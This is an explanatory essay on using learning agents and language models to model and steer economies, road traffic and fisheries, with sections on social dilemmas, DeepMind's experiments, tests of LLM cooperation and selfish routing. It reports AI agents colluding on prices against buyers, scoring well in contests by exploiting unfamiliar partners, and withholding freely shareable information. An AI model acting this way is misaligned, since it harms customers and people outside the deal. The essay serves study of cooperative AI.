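# Using AI to Understand and Steer Economies, Traffic and Ecosystems: Cooperation, Failure and Capture

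## Economies, roads and fisheries as systems of many agents

An economy, a road network and a fishery are all multi-agent systems, meaning that their outcomes depend on the choices of several decision-makers, each with its own aims and information. No single person decides the price of bread, the length of the morning traffic queue or the number of cod left in the sea; each results from what many people do. Economists and game theorists (game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose) have long studied such systems on paper. In February 2017, five researchers at DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, suggested studying them with learning programs. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a post on the laboratory's website, described how such programs behaved in two simple video games. The researchers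 concluded that this kind of work might let people "better understand and control complex multi-agent systems" such as the economy, traffic and the ecological health of the planet.

They claimed only that we "may be able to" do this, because all of these systems depend on continued cooperation. Their most concrete proposal was a test bed in which researchers could try out policies on simulated populations before anyone tried them on real ones. They named no policy and made no forecast about any actual market or road. In the technical paper behind the post, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) were even more reserved, writing only that one "could" use their techniques to simulate the effects of outside interventions. Bloomberg News' *Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill or Cooperate* (2017) reported that the research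 had no immediate real-world application.

### Payoffs and dilemmas

An agent is anything that makes choices in pursuit of a goal, such as a shopper. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over time in pursuit of a goal. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one agent, such as the minutes a commuter saves by leaving early. An equilibrium is a state in which no agent can do better by changing its own choice alone. It need not be a good state. When the whole audience at a concert stands, anyone who sits down sees nothing, so everyone keeps standing, although they would all see just as well if everyone sat. An externality is a cost or benefit of one agent's choice that falls on others, such as the smoke in the street when a household burns wet wood. Reinforcement learning means training an agent by trial and error to raise its total reward, much as a newcomer to a town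 tries several routes to work and comes to favour the quickest.

In a social dilemma, each agent is tempted to act in a way that leaves everyone worse off if everyone does it. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version that Leibo and colleagues used, the police hold two suspects separately and offer each the same deal for testifying against the other. If both stay silent, each serves one year on a minor charge. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Testifying shortens a suspect's sentence by a year whatever the other does, so both testify, and each serves a year longer than if both had stayed silent.

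Game theorists call keeping quiet "cooperating" and testifying "defecting", and they use four letters for a player's possible payoffs. R is the reward when both cooperate and P the punishment when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T, for temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. A two-player game is a social dilemma, in the formulation that Leibo and colleagues adopted, when the payoffs meet four conditions:

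1. R > P: both cooperating beats both defecting.
2. R > S: both cooperating beats being the only one who cooperates.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, which they label greed, or P > S, which they label fear, or both.

Greed and fear here are differences between payoffs, not feelings. Three classic games meet the conditions in different ways. Each cell below gives the first player's payoff and then the second's.

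| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 0, 4 | 1, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 4, 0 | 4, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The third condition is the least obvious. If T in the Prisoner's Dilemma column were 7 instead of 4, two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 each, more than the 3 they get from steady cooperation. It would then be unclear what "cooperating" should mean.

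In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both greed and fear push players towards defection, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Greed is present, because defecting against a cooperator yields 4 instead of 3, but fear is not, because a player facing a defector does better to give way and get 1 than to crash and get 0. The game has two equilibria, and a different driver gives way in each. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium because a hunter who expects the other to help gets 4 from hunting the stag and only 3 from chasing hares. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, sustained only by each hunter's fear that the other will chase hares.

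These differences matter to a coordinator, meaning the person, firm or AI system that sets the rules, prices or recommendations that other agents respond to. Stag hunters need little more than reliable news that the other is coming. Players of Chicken need some way to settle who gives way. The prisoners would defect even if they knew for certain that the other would stay silent, so somebody has to change their payoffs. Anyone who hopes to control a fishery therefore has to find out which game the fishers are playing, because a mistake could lead to a tax when the fishers only needed a way to communicate.

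Real dilemmas are also more complicated than a two-by-two table. Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, give fresh water, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems as examples. People overfish to varying degrees over months, while watching what others do, rather than making a single choice to defect. To capture this, the DeepMind researchers introduced the sequential social dilemma, a game of many steps in which cooperating and defecting are courses of behaviour that agents have to learn. Leibo and colleagues sort the learned behaviours into cooperative and defecting ones, play them against each other and average the rewards. If the four averages satisfy the conditions above, the game counts as a dilemma.

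### Cooperation that nobody else wants

Suppose two petrol stations are on the same road. Each would earn more by undercutting the other, but both earn less if both cut their prices. If "cooperate" means charging a high price and "defect" means charging a low one, the Prisoner's Dilemma column could represent their daily profits in thousands, and all four conditions hold. By the definition, two owners who agree to keep the price high have escaped a social dilemma.

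The drivers who fill up there pay for the station owners' cooperation, but the table leaves out the effect on drivers. In general, the conditions guarantee that cooperation is good for the players in the table, but not that it is good for anyone else. It helps to distinguish three terms. Coordination is fitting one's actions to those of others, whether or not interests conflict, as when everyone in a country drives on the same side of the road. Cooperation is acting for a joint benefit despite a private temptation not to. Collusion is cooperation within a group at the expense of people outside it, so the station owners are both cooperating and colluding.

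The line is not always easy to draw. When fishers agree to land fewer cod, the price rises and this season's buyers pay more. But without the agreement, there may be no cod to buy in ten years. Whether the agreement is welcome depends on whose interests count and over what period, so it can't be judged from a table of the fishers' payoffs alone.

AI agents can therefore go wrong by cooperating too little or too much. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides these failures into three kinds, according to whether cooperation is desirable in the setting and whether the agents share a goal.

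Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together. To show this, the researchers trained one language model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left, then had both respond to the same road scenes. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the researchers built in the clash, the result doesn't indicate how often such clashes would happen on real roads, but it does show that two agents can block an ambulance even when each follows a sensible rule.

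They use "conflict" broadly. When agents have goals that differ but overlap, any outcome counts as conflict if the agents could have made at least one of them better off without making another worse off. This includes wars, lawsuits and emptied fishing grounds. In one of their examples, an AI assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user choose later. One such assistant would be a nuisance, but reservations would become useless if everyone in town used one.

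The third kind is collusion, which arises where people want the agents to compete, especially in markets. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They don't expect the same for conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' goals and may get worse as the agents become more capable. That seems right, since more capable pricing programs have no more reason to charge customers less and are better able to keep prices high.

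### The 2017 proposal as an argument

With these terms in hand, the reasoning behind the DeepMind post looks roughly like this:

1. Economies, traffic and ecosystems depend on cooperation.
2. Learning agents in simulated dilemmas reproduce the forces that make or break cooperation.
3. Interventions tested on such agents carry over to the real systems.
4. So AI can help people to understand and control those systems.

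This argument is a reconstruction. Leibo and colleagues state the first premise and come close to stating the second, but they don't quite assert the third. The conclusion still needs the third premise, because a policy that works only on simulated agents can't control real ones.

The first premise, that these systems depend on cooperation, is true of a fishery but only partly true of an economy. Firms have to cooperate by honouring contracts and not stealing, but they also have to compete on price, and a planner who made sellers more cooperative in every respect would make buyers poorer. Much of traffic requires only coordination. It would be more accurate to say that each system depends on cooperation in some places and on its absence in others, and that someone has to decide where cooperation is wanted.

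There is some evidence for the second premise. In the two games, Gathering and Wolfpack, agents attacked each other more when food was scarce and hunted together more when joint hunting brought a larger reward, and people might well do the same. It is less clear what the agents are models of. In the post, Leibo and colleagues present them as an approximation to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational gain-seeker of economic theory. In the paper, they describe a simpler agent that treats the other as part of its environment and does not reason about how the other learns, and they say the model covers only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit". Leibo also told Bloomberg News that the agents had no short-term memory and so could infer nothing about each other's intentions. Such agents cannot return a favour or hold a grudge, and much of human cooperation depends on people doing both.

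Within days, Morris (2017) questioned the third premise in a *Fortune* article, *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate*, objecting that real people are not consistently rational, so games between gain-maximising programs might reveal little about economies or traffic. Given what the paper says about habit, perfect rationality may be the wrong thing to object to. But a similar doubt remains, because nobody had shown that these programs' habits resemble those of drivers or shoppers.

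The post also assumes, without saying so, that whoever controls these systems will do so for the general benefit. Without that assumption, the conclusion can still be true, but it is no longer good news. The owners of the two petrol stations could also use a simulator to find the pricing rule that best discourages either of them from cutting prices. An accurate model is enough to understand a system, but controlling it requires someone with the power to change other people's payoffs, and the post doesn't say who that would be.

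### A wider programme, and agents inside the system

Two of the five researchers, Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel, helped turn the suggestion into a research programme three years later. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field devoted to helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Simulation is only a small part of this field, which would also include AI tools that help people cooperate, such as translation and reputation systems, and AI agents that are good at cooperating.

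Dafoe and colleagues name four abilities that cooperation requires and illustrate them all with self-driving cars. A car needs understanding to tell whether a pedestrian staring at a phone has noticed it, and communication to obey a police officer's wave. It needs commitment when it has to cross several lanes of heavy traffic and another car will make room only if the first is sure to keep moving. The fourth ability, institutions, belongs to the whole population of drivers and consists of shared rules and norms, such as a well-chosen congestion charge. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the perspective of an individual, who wants to do well among others, from that of a planner, who wants the whole population to do well. The 2017 talk of controlling economies and traffic takes the planner's perspective.

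Part of their case was that AI researchers had been studying the wrong games. Chess, Go and two-player poker are games of pure conflict, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Using a rough keyword search, they estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of machine-learning papers' citations to multi-agent work went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent for economics papers. Yet pure conflict is rare even in theory. If two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and in the great majority the players have at least some interest in common.

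Unlike the 2017 post, the 2020 paper discusses the risk that the results will serve the wrong people. Dafoe and colleagues warn that better cooperation can harm those it leaves out, as when firms collude, and that insight into how institutions work may help with "manipulating institutions to serve a narrow set of interests". They still hypothesize that large and *broadly distributed* gains in cooperative skill tend to do good on balance, and they give three arguments. First, cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect. Second, gains in the skill of coercion tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, as when two chess players both train. Third, large cooperative groupings seem to have done better than small parasitic ones in both evolution and history.

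The hypothesis depends heavily on the words "broadly distributed". The first argument applies equally to the two petrol stations, so it can reassure only if most people are inside some cooperating group. The second fails if one party has the skill and the rest do not, as would happen with a single coordinator that sets tolls for a whole city or taxes for a whole country. The hypothesis may well be correct for a world in which everybody has a capable AI negotiator, but it gives little support to the planner.

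DeepMind continued the technical work. In *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) describe methods for approximating equilibria among very large populations, which their team had applied to vehicle routing. They also describe research on mechanism design, which means choosing rules, prices or taxes so that self-interested agents produce a desired outcome.

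By then AI agents were acting in these systems as well as modelling them. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017, the year of the DeepMind post. In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues still considered groups of advanced AI agents relatively rare, but some were already trading assets worth millions of dollars. A program trained by trial and error may be a poor model of a fisher or a shopper, but it is a much better model of another program trained the same way, so the second premise is stronger wherever such programs do the buying, selling or driving. The unstated premise is harder to accept in those places, because each program acts on somebody's behalf and somebody will own the coordinator too.

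## How self-interested learning agents come to cooperate or fight

In 2017, the evidence that learning agents reproduce the forces behind cooperation came from two small video games, Gathering and Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues designed the games so that agents had to learn both whether to cooperate or defect and how to do it. Similarly, two people carrying a sofa downstairs must both be willing to help and also get it round the corner.

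### From a game to a payoff table

Both are Markov games, which have a set of possible states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for the probability of each next state after everyone acts, and a rule for each player's reward. In Gathering, the state is mainly the positions of the players and apples on a grid. Each player sees only the part of the grid around it and has eight actions: step in any of four directions, turn left or right, fire a beam, or stand still. A policy is a player's rule for choosing an action based on what it sees.

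Cooperation in such a game is a property of a whole policy rather than of any single step. Leibo and colleagues pick a behaviour they can count, such as how often a player fires the beam, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperating, those above the upper one as defecting, and those in between as neither. Pairing cooperating and defecting policies in every combination gives the four average payoffs that they test for a social dilemma. They call the table of these averages an "empirical payoff matrix".

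The researchers got both kinds of policy by training agents in different environments. In Gathering, the cooperators came from training runs with plentiful apples, and the defectors from runs with scarce ones. The payoff listed for two cooperators under scarcity is therefore what agents trained with plentiful apples would earn when apples are scarce. This is a reasonable way to fill in a payoff table, but no agent ever had to choose between the two policies.

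### The learning rule

Each agent had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in the agent's view and puts out one number for each action. This number, the Q-value, estimates how much reward the agent will collect from then on if it takes that action. Learning repeats three steps:

1. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, except that it sometimes acts at random in order to explore. The probability of a random action falls from 1 at the start of training to 0.1.
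2. The agent stores a record of what it saw, what it did, what reward it got and what it saw next. New records push out old ones.
3. The training program draws stored records at random and adjusts the network, moving each Q-value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

The third step follows this formula:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is what the agent saw, a its action, r the reward, and s′ and a′ the next view and a possible next action. The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. At the default γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37 per cent of an immediate one. Suppose an agent valued a step forward at 5, got an apple worth 1, and now values its best next action at 6. The reward plus the discounted value of that next action is 1 + 0.99 ×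 6 = 6.94, so with α at 0.1 the estimate rises from 5 to about 5.19.

The formula doesn't refer to the other player, so each "independent" learner treats its rival as part of an environment that keeps changing, because the rival is learning too. An agent may learn that an apple patch is safe and find much later that it no longer is, because its rival has learned to aim. Leibo and colleagues see this as realistic, though engineers often see it as a nuisance, because they wanted to find out what happens when everyone learns at once, not to design the best learner.

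### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two players collect apples worth one point each, and each apple grows back after a delay. A player that hits its rival twice with a beam removes the rival from the game for a while. Hitting earns no points, so its only benefit is time alone with the apples. The researchers varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a removed player stayed away, and trained agents for 40 million steps in each setting. The agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed a rival for longer. In settings where the firing rate changed with further training, it almost always rose.

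Most of the Gathering payoff tables that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed came from the chance to remove the rival and take everything. Fear came from the risk of not firing, since a rival can repeatedly remove a player that never fires. When both players fire, they tend to take turns being out, so each at least gets some time alone.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The larger reward reflects the idea that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, while two can guard it. With a larger team bonus or a wider capture radius, more captures involved both wolves. Some agents learned to meet first and hunt together, while others learned to find the prey and wait beside it for a partner. Depending on the settings, the payoff tables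 matched Chicken, the Stag Hunt or the Prisoner's Dilemma. The tables leave out the prey, just as the petrol stations' table left out the drivers.

### Why larger networks fought more in one game and less in the other

The researchers then changed the agents and left the games alone.

| Change to the agents | Effect in Gathering | Effect in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network | More firing | More joint hunting |
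| More weight on future rewards | More firing | More lone hunting |
| Larger store of past experience | Less firing | More joint hunting |

The central result, in the first row, is that a larger network made agents less cooperative in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues note that the Gathering effect held however scarce the apples were. In their explanation, extra capacity favours whichever behaviour is harder to learn, whether that is peaceful or aggressive. In Gathering, picking apples hardly depends on the other player, but hitting a moving rival takes skill. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easier than hunting together, which requires each wolf to keep track of the other.

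The effect of discounting is more surprising, because patient agents defected more in both games. In the theory of repeated games, patience helps cooperation because a patient player has more to lose from retaliation. The agents' lack of short-term memory may be why this benefit didn't appear. For Gathering, the researchers suggest that patient agents fire more because firing takes time now but lets them collect apples undisturbed later. The larger store of experience seems to have helped agents dodge more than it helped them aim, and in Wolfpack it gave them more chances to learn to hunt together.

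### How far this supports the premise

Gathering and Wolfpack can both produce a Prisoner's Dilemma table, so an adviser who saw only the tables would recommend the same thing for both. The simulations revealed a difference between the games that does not appear in the tables. This is probably the best argument for the 2017 programme, but it also creates a problem for anyone who wants to use it. Whether it is harder to learn to cheat on a fishing quota or to keep to one depends on patrols, equipment and how fish move, and a simulation that gets this wrong could get even the direction of an effect wrong.

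The evidence is also thin. It comes from two network sizes in two games, and the default networks had only two layers of 32 units. The designers decided how hard the beam was to aim, and an easier weapon might well have made small networks just as aggressive. The agents represent only habit, which may cover how a driver merges but not how a company decides to buy a second trawler. The two players cannot talk, make promises or appeal to anyone else, so the games leave out most of the ways people settle such disputes. The premise therefore holds for a few basic forces, such as scarcity and the rewards of teamwork, and remains open for the rest.

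### Guilt, envy and reciprocity

DeepMind researchers soon moved to larger groups. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used two five-player games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, and a stripped patch never recovers. A two-by-two table can't show the payoffs for five players, so the researchers plotted what one player would earn by cooperating or defecting for each possible number of other cooperators. Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games.

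The researchers then borrowed a model of fairness from behavioural economics and gave agents a private penalty for inequality:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

In this formula, r is a player's recent reward, N is the number of players, and each sum runs over the other players. The α term, loosely envy, penalises being behind, and the β term, loosely guilt, penalises being ahead. The strongest results came with α at 5 and β at 0.05. With these values, if one of five players has 10 apples and the rest have 5, the guilt term subtracts 0.25 points from the leader and the envy term subtracts 6.25 from each of the others.

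Guilt worked in Cleanup, where an agent could reduce its lead by cleaning the river, which made apples grow for others. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently did the cleaning. Envy worked in Harvest, where players could fine each other. Each fine took 1 point from the player who issued it and 50 from the target. One envious agent was enough to stop the others from over-picking, but the fines destroyed much of what the group gained. Guilt caused no such loss, but it worked only when most of the group had it, because selfish players could exploit the guilty ones.

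In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019), Eccles, Hughes and colleagues trained selfish "innovators" alongside "imitators", whose extra reward fell with the square of the difference between their own niceness and the innovator's. In one version, a second network estimated niceness by how much a player's actions raised or lowered another's expected future reward. When an innovator behaved badly, the whole group soon did too, so the innovator learned to behave well. When the researchers removed the imitators and continued training, the innovators went back to free-riding.

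Both studies show how to build cooperative agents better than they explain how selfish ones come to cooperate, because the researchers supplied the guilt or the reciprocity themselves. Regulators can't make a fishing fleet feel guilt, and although a developer could build something like it into AI agents, the developer would then have to consider who else those agents will interact with.

### Tests with unfamiliar partners

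*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) addresses this worry with a test suite. Its example is a maker of self-driving cars that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Melting Pot lets developers train agents in a game as much as they like, then tests them in the same game with unfamiliar agents. The first version had 21 games and about 85 such tests. Some tests place a few of the developer's agents among many unfamiliar ones, some do the reverse, and some fill the game with copies of one agent to see what happens if everyone behaves that way. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the tests use unfamiliar agents because agents that train together can adapt so closely to one another that researchers mistake this for progress.

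The 2021 tests supported this. The researchers trained some agents to raise the whole group's reward instead of their own, and on average these "prosocial" agents did worse than selfish ones. In the Stag Hunt, some of them scored about as well as selfish agents in training but fell closer to the level of random play in the tests. They had met only cooperators in training, and defectors exploited them in the tests. In Cleanup, however, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than chance.

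*Beyond the high score* (2025) reports that the later Melting Pot contest scored each entry by the average reward of its own agents, so an entry could do well by exploiting the strangers. The 2021 team had proposed measuring the strangers' rewards too, to check for side effects on people.

### Whether more capable language models cooperate more

Most new work uses language models, which have already learned what a Prisoner's Dilemma is before they play a game. They don't need 40 million steps to learn to aim, so the 2017 explanation of why capacity matters doesn't carry over directly.

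Early evidence that reasoning makes models selfish was mixed. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a game in which each could contribute up to 20 tokens to a common pot. The experiment multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members. The copies could also choose to join a group that allowed fines and rewards. Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people had in an earlier experiment, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. But another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more when the researchers set it to reason harder, 12.6 tokens instead of 9.3.

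Newer models make the link between reasoning and defection even less clear. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models nearly always defect in one-off dilemmas, with or without reasoning. The researchers had told each model to maximise its own points, so defecting was the right answer. Capable models also cooperate when that is the right answer. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), three reasoning models cooperated every time in a "harmony game", which has no conflict between private and joint interest, while non-reasoning models made mistakes.

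Tewolde and colleagues then tested the models under different rules. On a scale where 0 is what everyone earns by defecting and 1 is what everyone earns by cooperating, the models averaged 0.07 in the plain games. They averaged 0.59 when they played the same partner repeatedly, 0.70 when they could hand their decision to a mediator, and 0.80 when they could sign contracts to pay each other. Showing models a new partner's record raised the average only to between 0.23 and 0.32. GPT-4o, an older model that cooperated about half the time in most of the plain games, did worst under mediation and contracts. More capable models seem better at finding whichever strategy the rules reward, whether that is cooperation or defection.

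But incentives don't explain everything. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company developed a model predicted its cooperation rate better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Among OpenAI's small models the rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent over successive generations, while Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8. Many of these games ran for ten rounds, which partly explains why Affonso saw more cooperation than Tewolde and colleagues did. But in the last round, when nobody could retaliate, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro never did, a gap that seems to reflect training rather than ability.

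Some models fail to help others even when they lose nothing by it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten copies of a model to maximise their joint revenue by exchanging information, which the sender could share at no loss. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent, and across eight models general capability did not predict success. When the researchers automated the sending of information, o3 reached 95 per cent. When they instead automated the requests and left the sending to o3, it reached only 15 per cent, so its poor result came from not sharing. The evidence that o3-mini fails to cooperate is weaker than Yadav and colleagues suggest, because it answered about 95 per cent of requests in the ordinary game and its result collapsed only when automation flooded it with requests.

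These models are also doubtful stand-ins for people. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 29 per cent when partners kept changing, while a Qwen model cooperated in every round of both. The models' behaviour can also depend too much on small details. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, answering without reasoning, cooperated 99 per cent of the time when shown one past round and 25 per cent when shown 80, while the larger version stayed at 100 per cent. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), six of nine models switched from defecting to cooperating once told that the other player was sufficiently similar to them. Two of the models tested responded even to similarity scores that were random noise.

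The closest successor to the 2017 experiments uses much more recent models. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, including Leibo, 2026) put GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and six other models into versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. Teams of five copies of a model played five trials on the same map, keeping notes between trials but unable to talk. Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both games, but in nearly every team fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on, and no team kept its orchard alive to the end of a trial. Claude's team made its orchard last much longer than the other teams did by waiting for apples to regrow. From the third trial on, however, its agents concluded that restraint was pointless because their teammates, which were copies of the same model, would take the apples anyway. This is the same fear that arises in the Stag Hunt, and greater ability to reason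 did not remove it. The study used only three maps per game, so the exact rankings may not hold.

Another experiment mixed five different models in one game. In Cleanup, Claude kept cleaning after it noticed that others had stopped, and the mixed group collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's own. Claude earned far less than it had when playing with copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained most. In Harvest, Claude stopped limiting its harvest, and the orchard died as quickly as it did with the weaker models. These results suggest that a company choosing one of these models to act for it in Cleanup would do better with a free-rider, though this depends on someone else choosing Claude.

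## Road traffic: selfish route choice, tolls and automated cars

Drivers face a temptation like the one in Cleanup and Harvest when a quick road slows down as it fills, because each driver who takes it saves time but slightly delays everyone else on it. Traffic engineers have modelled this for decades as an equilibrium among drivers, so the 2017 idea of testing policies on simulated agents was less new for roads than for most other systems. Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025) explain in *Transportation Network Analysis* that planners use such models to predict the effects of an extra motorway lane or a lower bridge toll, and add that people, unlike trusses or beams, can behave unpredictably.

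### Two roads and a toll

Suppose many drivers travel each morning between two towns joined by two roads. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road is shorter but slows down as it fills, taking x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do. Even with every driver on it, the narrow road takes no longer than the wide one, so nobody has a reason to avoid it. At equilibrium everyone is on the narrow road and every trip takes an hour.

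A planner who could assign drivers to roads would instead look for the lowest average time:

average time = (1 − x) × 1 + x × x

The average travel time is lowest when x is 1/2. Half the drivers then take an hour and the other half take half an hour, so the average is 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is the total travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. Here it is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3, so selfish route choice makes the average trip a third longer than it needs to be.

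The difference comes from an externality. A driver who joins the narrow road slows down everyone already there, and these small delays add up to x hours, or half an hour at the best split. If the planner charges a toll that drivers consider as bad as half an hour's delay, drivers compare one hour on the wide road with x + 1/2 on the narrow one. The two are equal when x is 1/2, so the toll produces the best split without anyone assigning drivers to roads.

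The toll doesn't directly make any driver better off. Those on the narrow road now lose half an hour and pay the equivalent of another half hour, which leaves them as well off as before. The whole gain is toll revenue, so it goes to whoever keeps that revenue. The example also assumes that everyone values time equally. If they don't, the same toll will keep some people off the narrow road and barely affect others.

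### A new road that makes every trip longer

In the two-road example, drivers make poor use of an existing road. Building a new road can also slow drivers down, an effect called Braess's paradox after the mathematician Dietrich Braess.

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city centre. The northern route starts on a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and ends on a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. Drivers split evenly, so each narrow road carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, and every trip takes 65 minutes.

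The city then builds a very fast link between the two routes, which lets drivers use both narrow roads and neither wide one. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 cars on it, so it is always faster than a wide road. Everyone therefore drives both narrow roads, and every trip takes 80 minutes. A driver who went back to one of the old routes would need 85 minutes.

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with 4,000 players. If nobody else used the link, a driver who took it would get to work in 40 minutes instead of 65. Leibo and colleagues call this temptation greed. If everybody else used it, a driver who refused would lose five minutes, which corresponds to what they call fear. As with the two prisoners, knowing what the others plan to do wouldn't change a driver's best choice.

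Closing the link would bring everyone back to 65 minutes, but a planner could do slightly better by letting exactly 500 drivers use it. Those 500 would need 45 minutes and the other 3,500 would need 67.5, for an average of about 64.7. This best outcome is unequal, and it is also unstable because each of the 3,500 would rather be among the 500.

In *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002), the computer scientists Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved a limit on how much time drivers can waste like this. Their result holds for road networks of any size or shape, under these conditions:

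- Each driver is too small a part of the traffic to affect travel times alone.
- The number of trips between each pair of places is fixed.
- The time on each road depends only on the traffic on that road, and equals a fixed time plus a constant multiple of the traffic.

The price of anarchy is then at most 4/3. The two-road example reaches this limit. The example with 4,000 commuters stays below it, at about 1.24, since they take 80 minutes instead of 64.7.

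How reassuring the result is depends mostly on the last condition. As a real road fills, traffic hardly slows at first and then slows sharply, and a US Bureau of Public Roads formula that engineers often use raises traffic volume to the fourth power. Suppose the narrow road in the two-road example took x⁴ hours instead of x. Everyone would still use it and need an hour, but the best split would reduce the average to about 0.47 hours. The price of anarchy would be about 2.15, and with higher powers it can grow without limit.

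*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) gives 2 as the upper limit on the price of anarchy when travel times merely rise with traffic. The x⁴ example shows that this can't be right. The theorem for such cases instead says that selfish drivers spend no more total time travelling than twice as many drivers would under perfect routing. This is a much weaker guarantee, and coordination could still save a lot of time on a busy network that satisfies it.

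### Congestion charges in real cities

Carissimo and colleagues consider it unclear whether real congestion charges reduce the price of anarchy at all. They cite reviews that find the benefits of road pricing exceed its costs, but note that these benefits come mainly from people making fewer car trips, and depend heavily on whether public transport offers an alternative. The two-road toll, by contrast, leaves the number of trips unchanged and moves some of them to another road.

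This is unsurprising given the design of many charges. When New York introduced its charge in January 2025, most cars paid one daily fee for entering Manhattan south of 60th Street, whichever streets they used. Such a fee gives people a reason to take the subway, but not to choose one street inside the zone over another. Faster traffic after such a charge would be good evidence that drivers respond to prices, but little evidence about whether a planner can use prices to steer them to the right roads. That would require a separate toll for each road and probably for each hour.

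Automated cars might fit the theory better. Carissimo and colleagues observe that a routing program may respond to tolls much as the models assume if it weighs time against money in a roughly rational way. They also raise the problem of fairness, since a toll changes poorer people's behaviour more than richer people's. Automation wouldn't solve this, because each car would presumably weigh time and money as its passenger does.

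### When everyone has the same app

When a navigation app shows a driver a short cut they didn't know about, the effect on that driver is the same as if the short cut had just been built. The following arithmetic is for a case in which the link between the two commuter routes has always existed, but only drivers with an app know about it.

| Drivers with the app | Their trip (minutes) | Everyone else's trip | Average |
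|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

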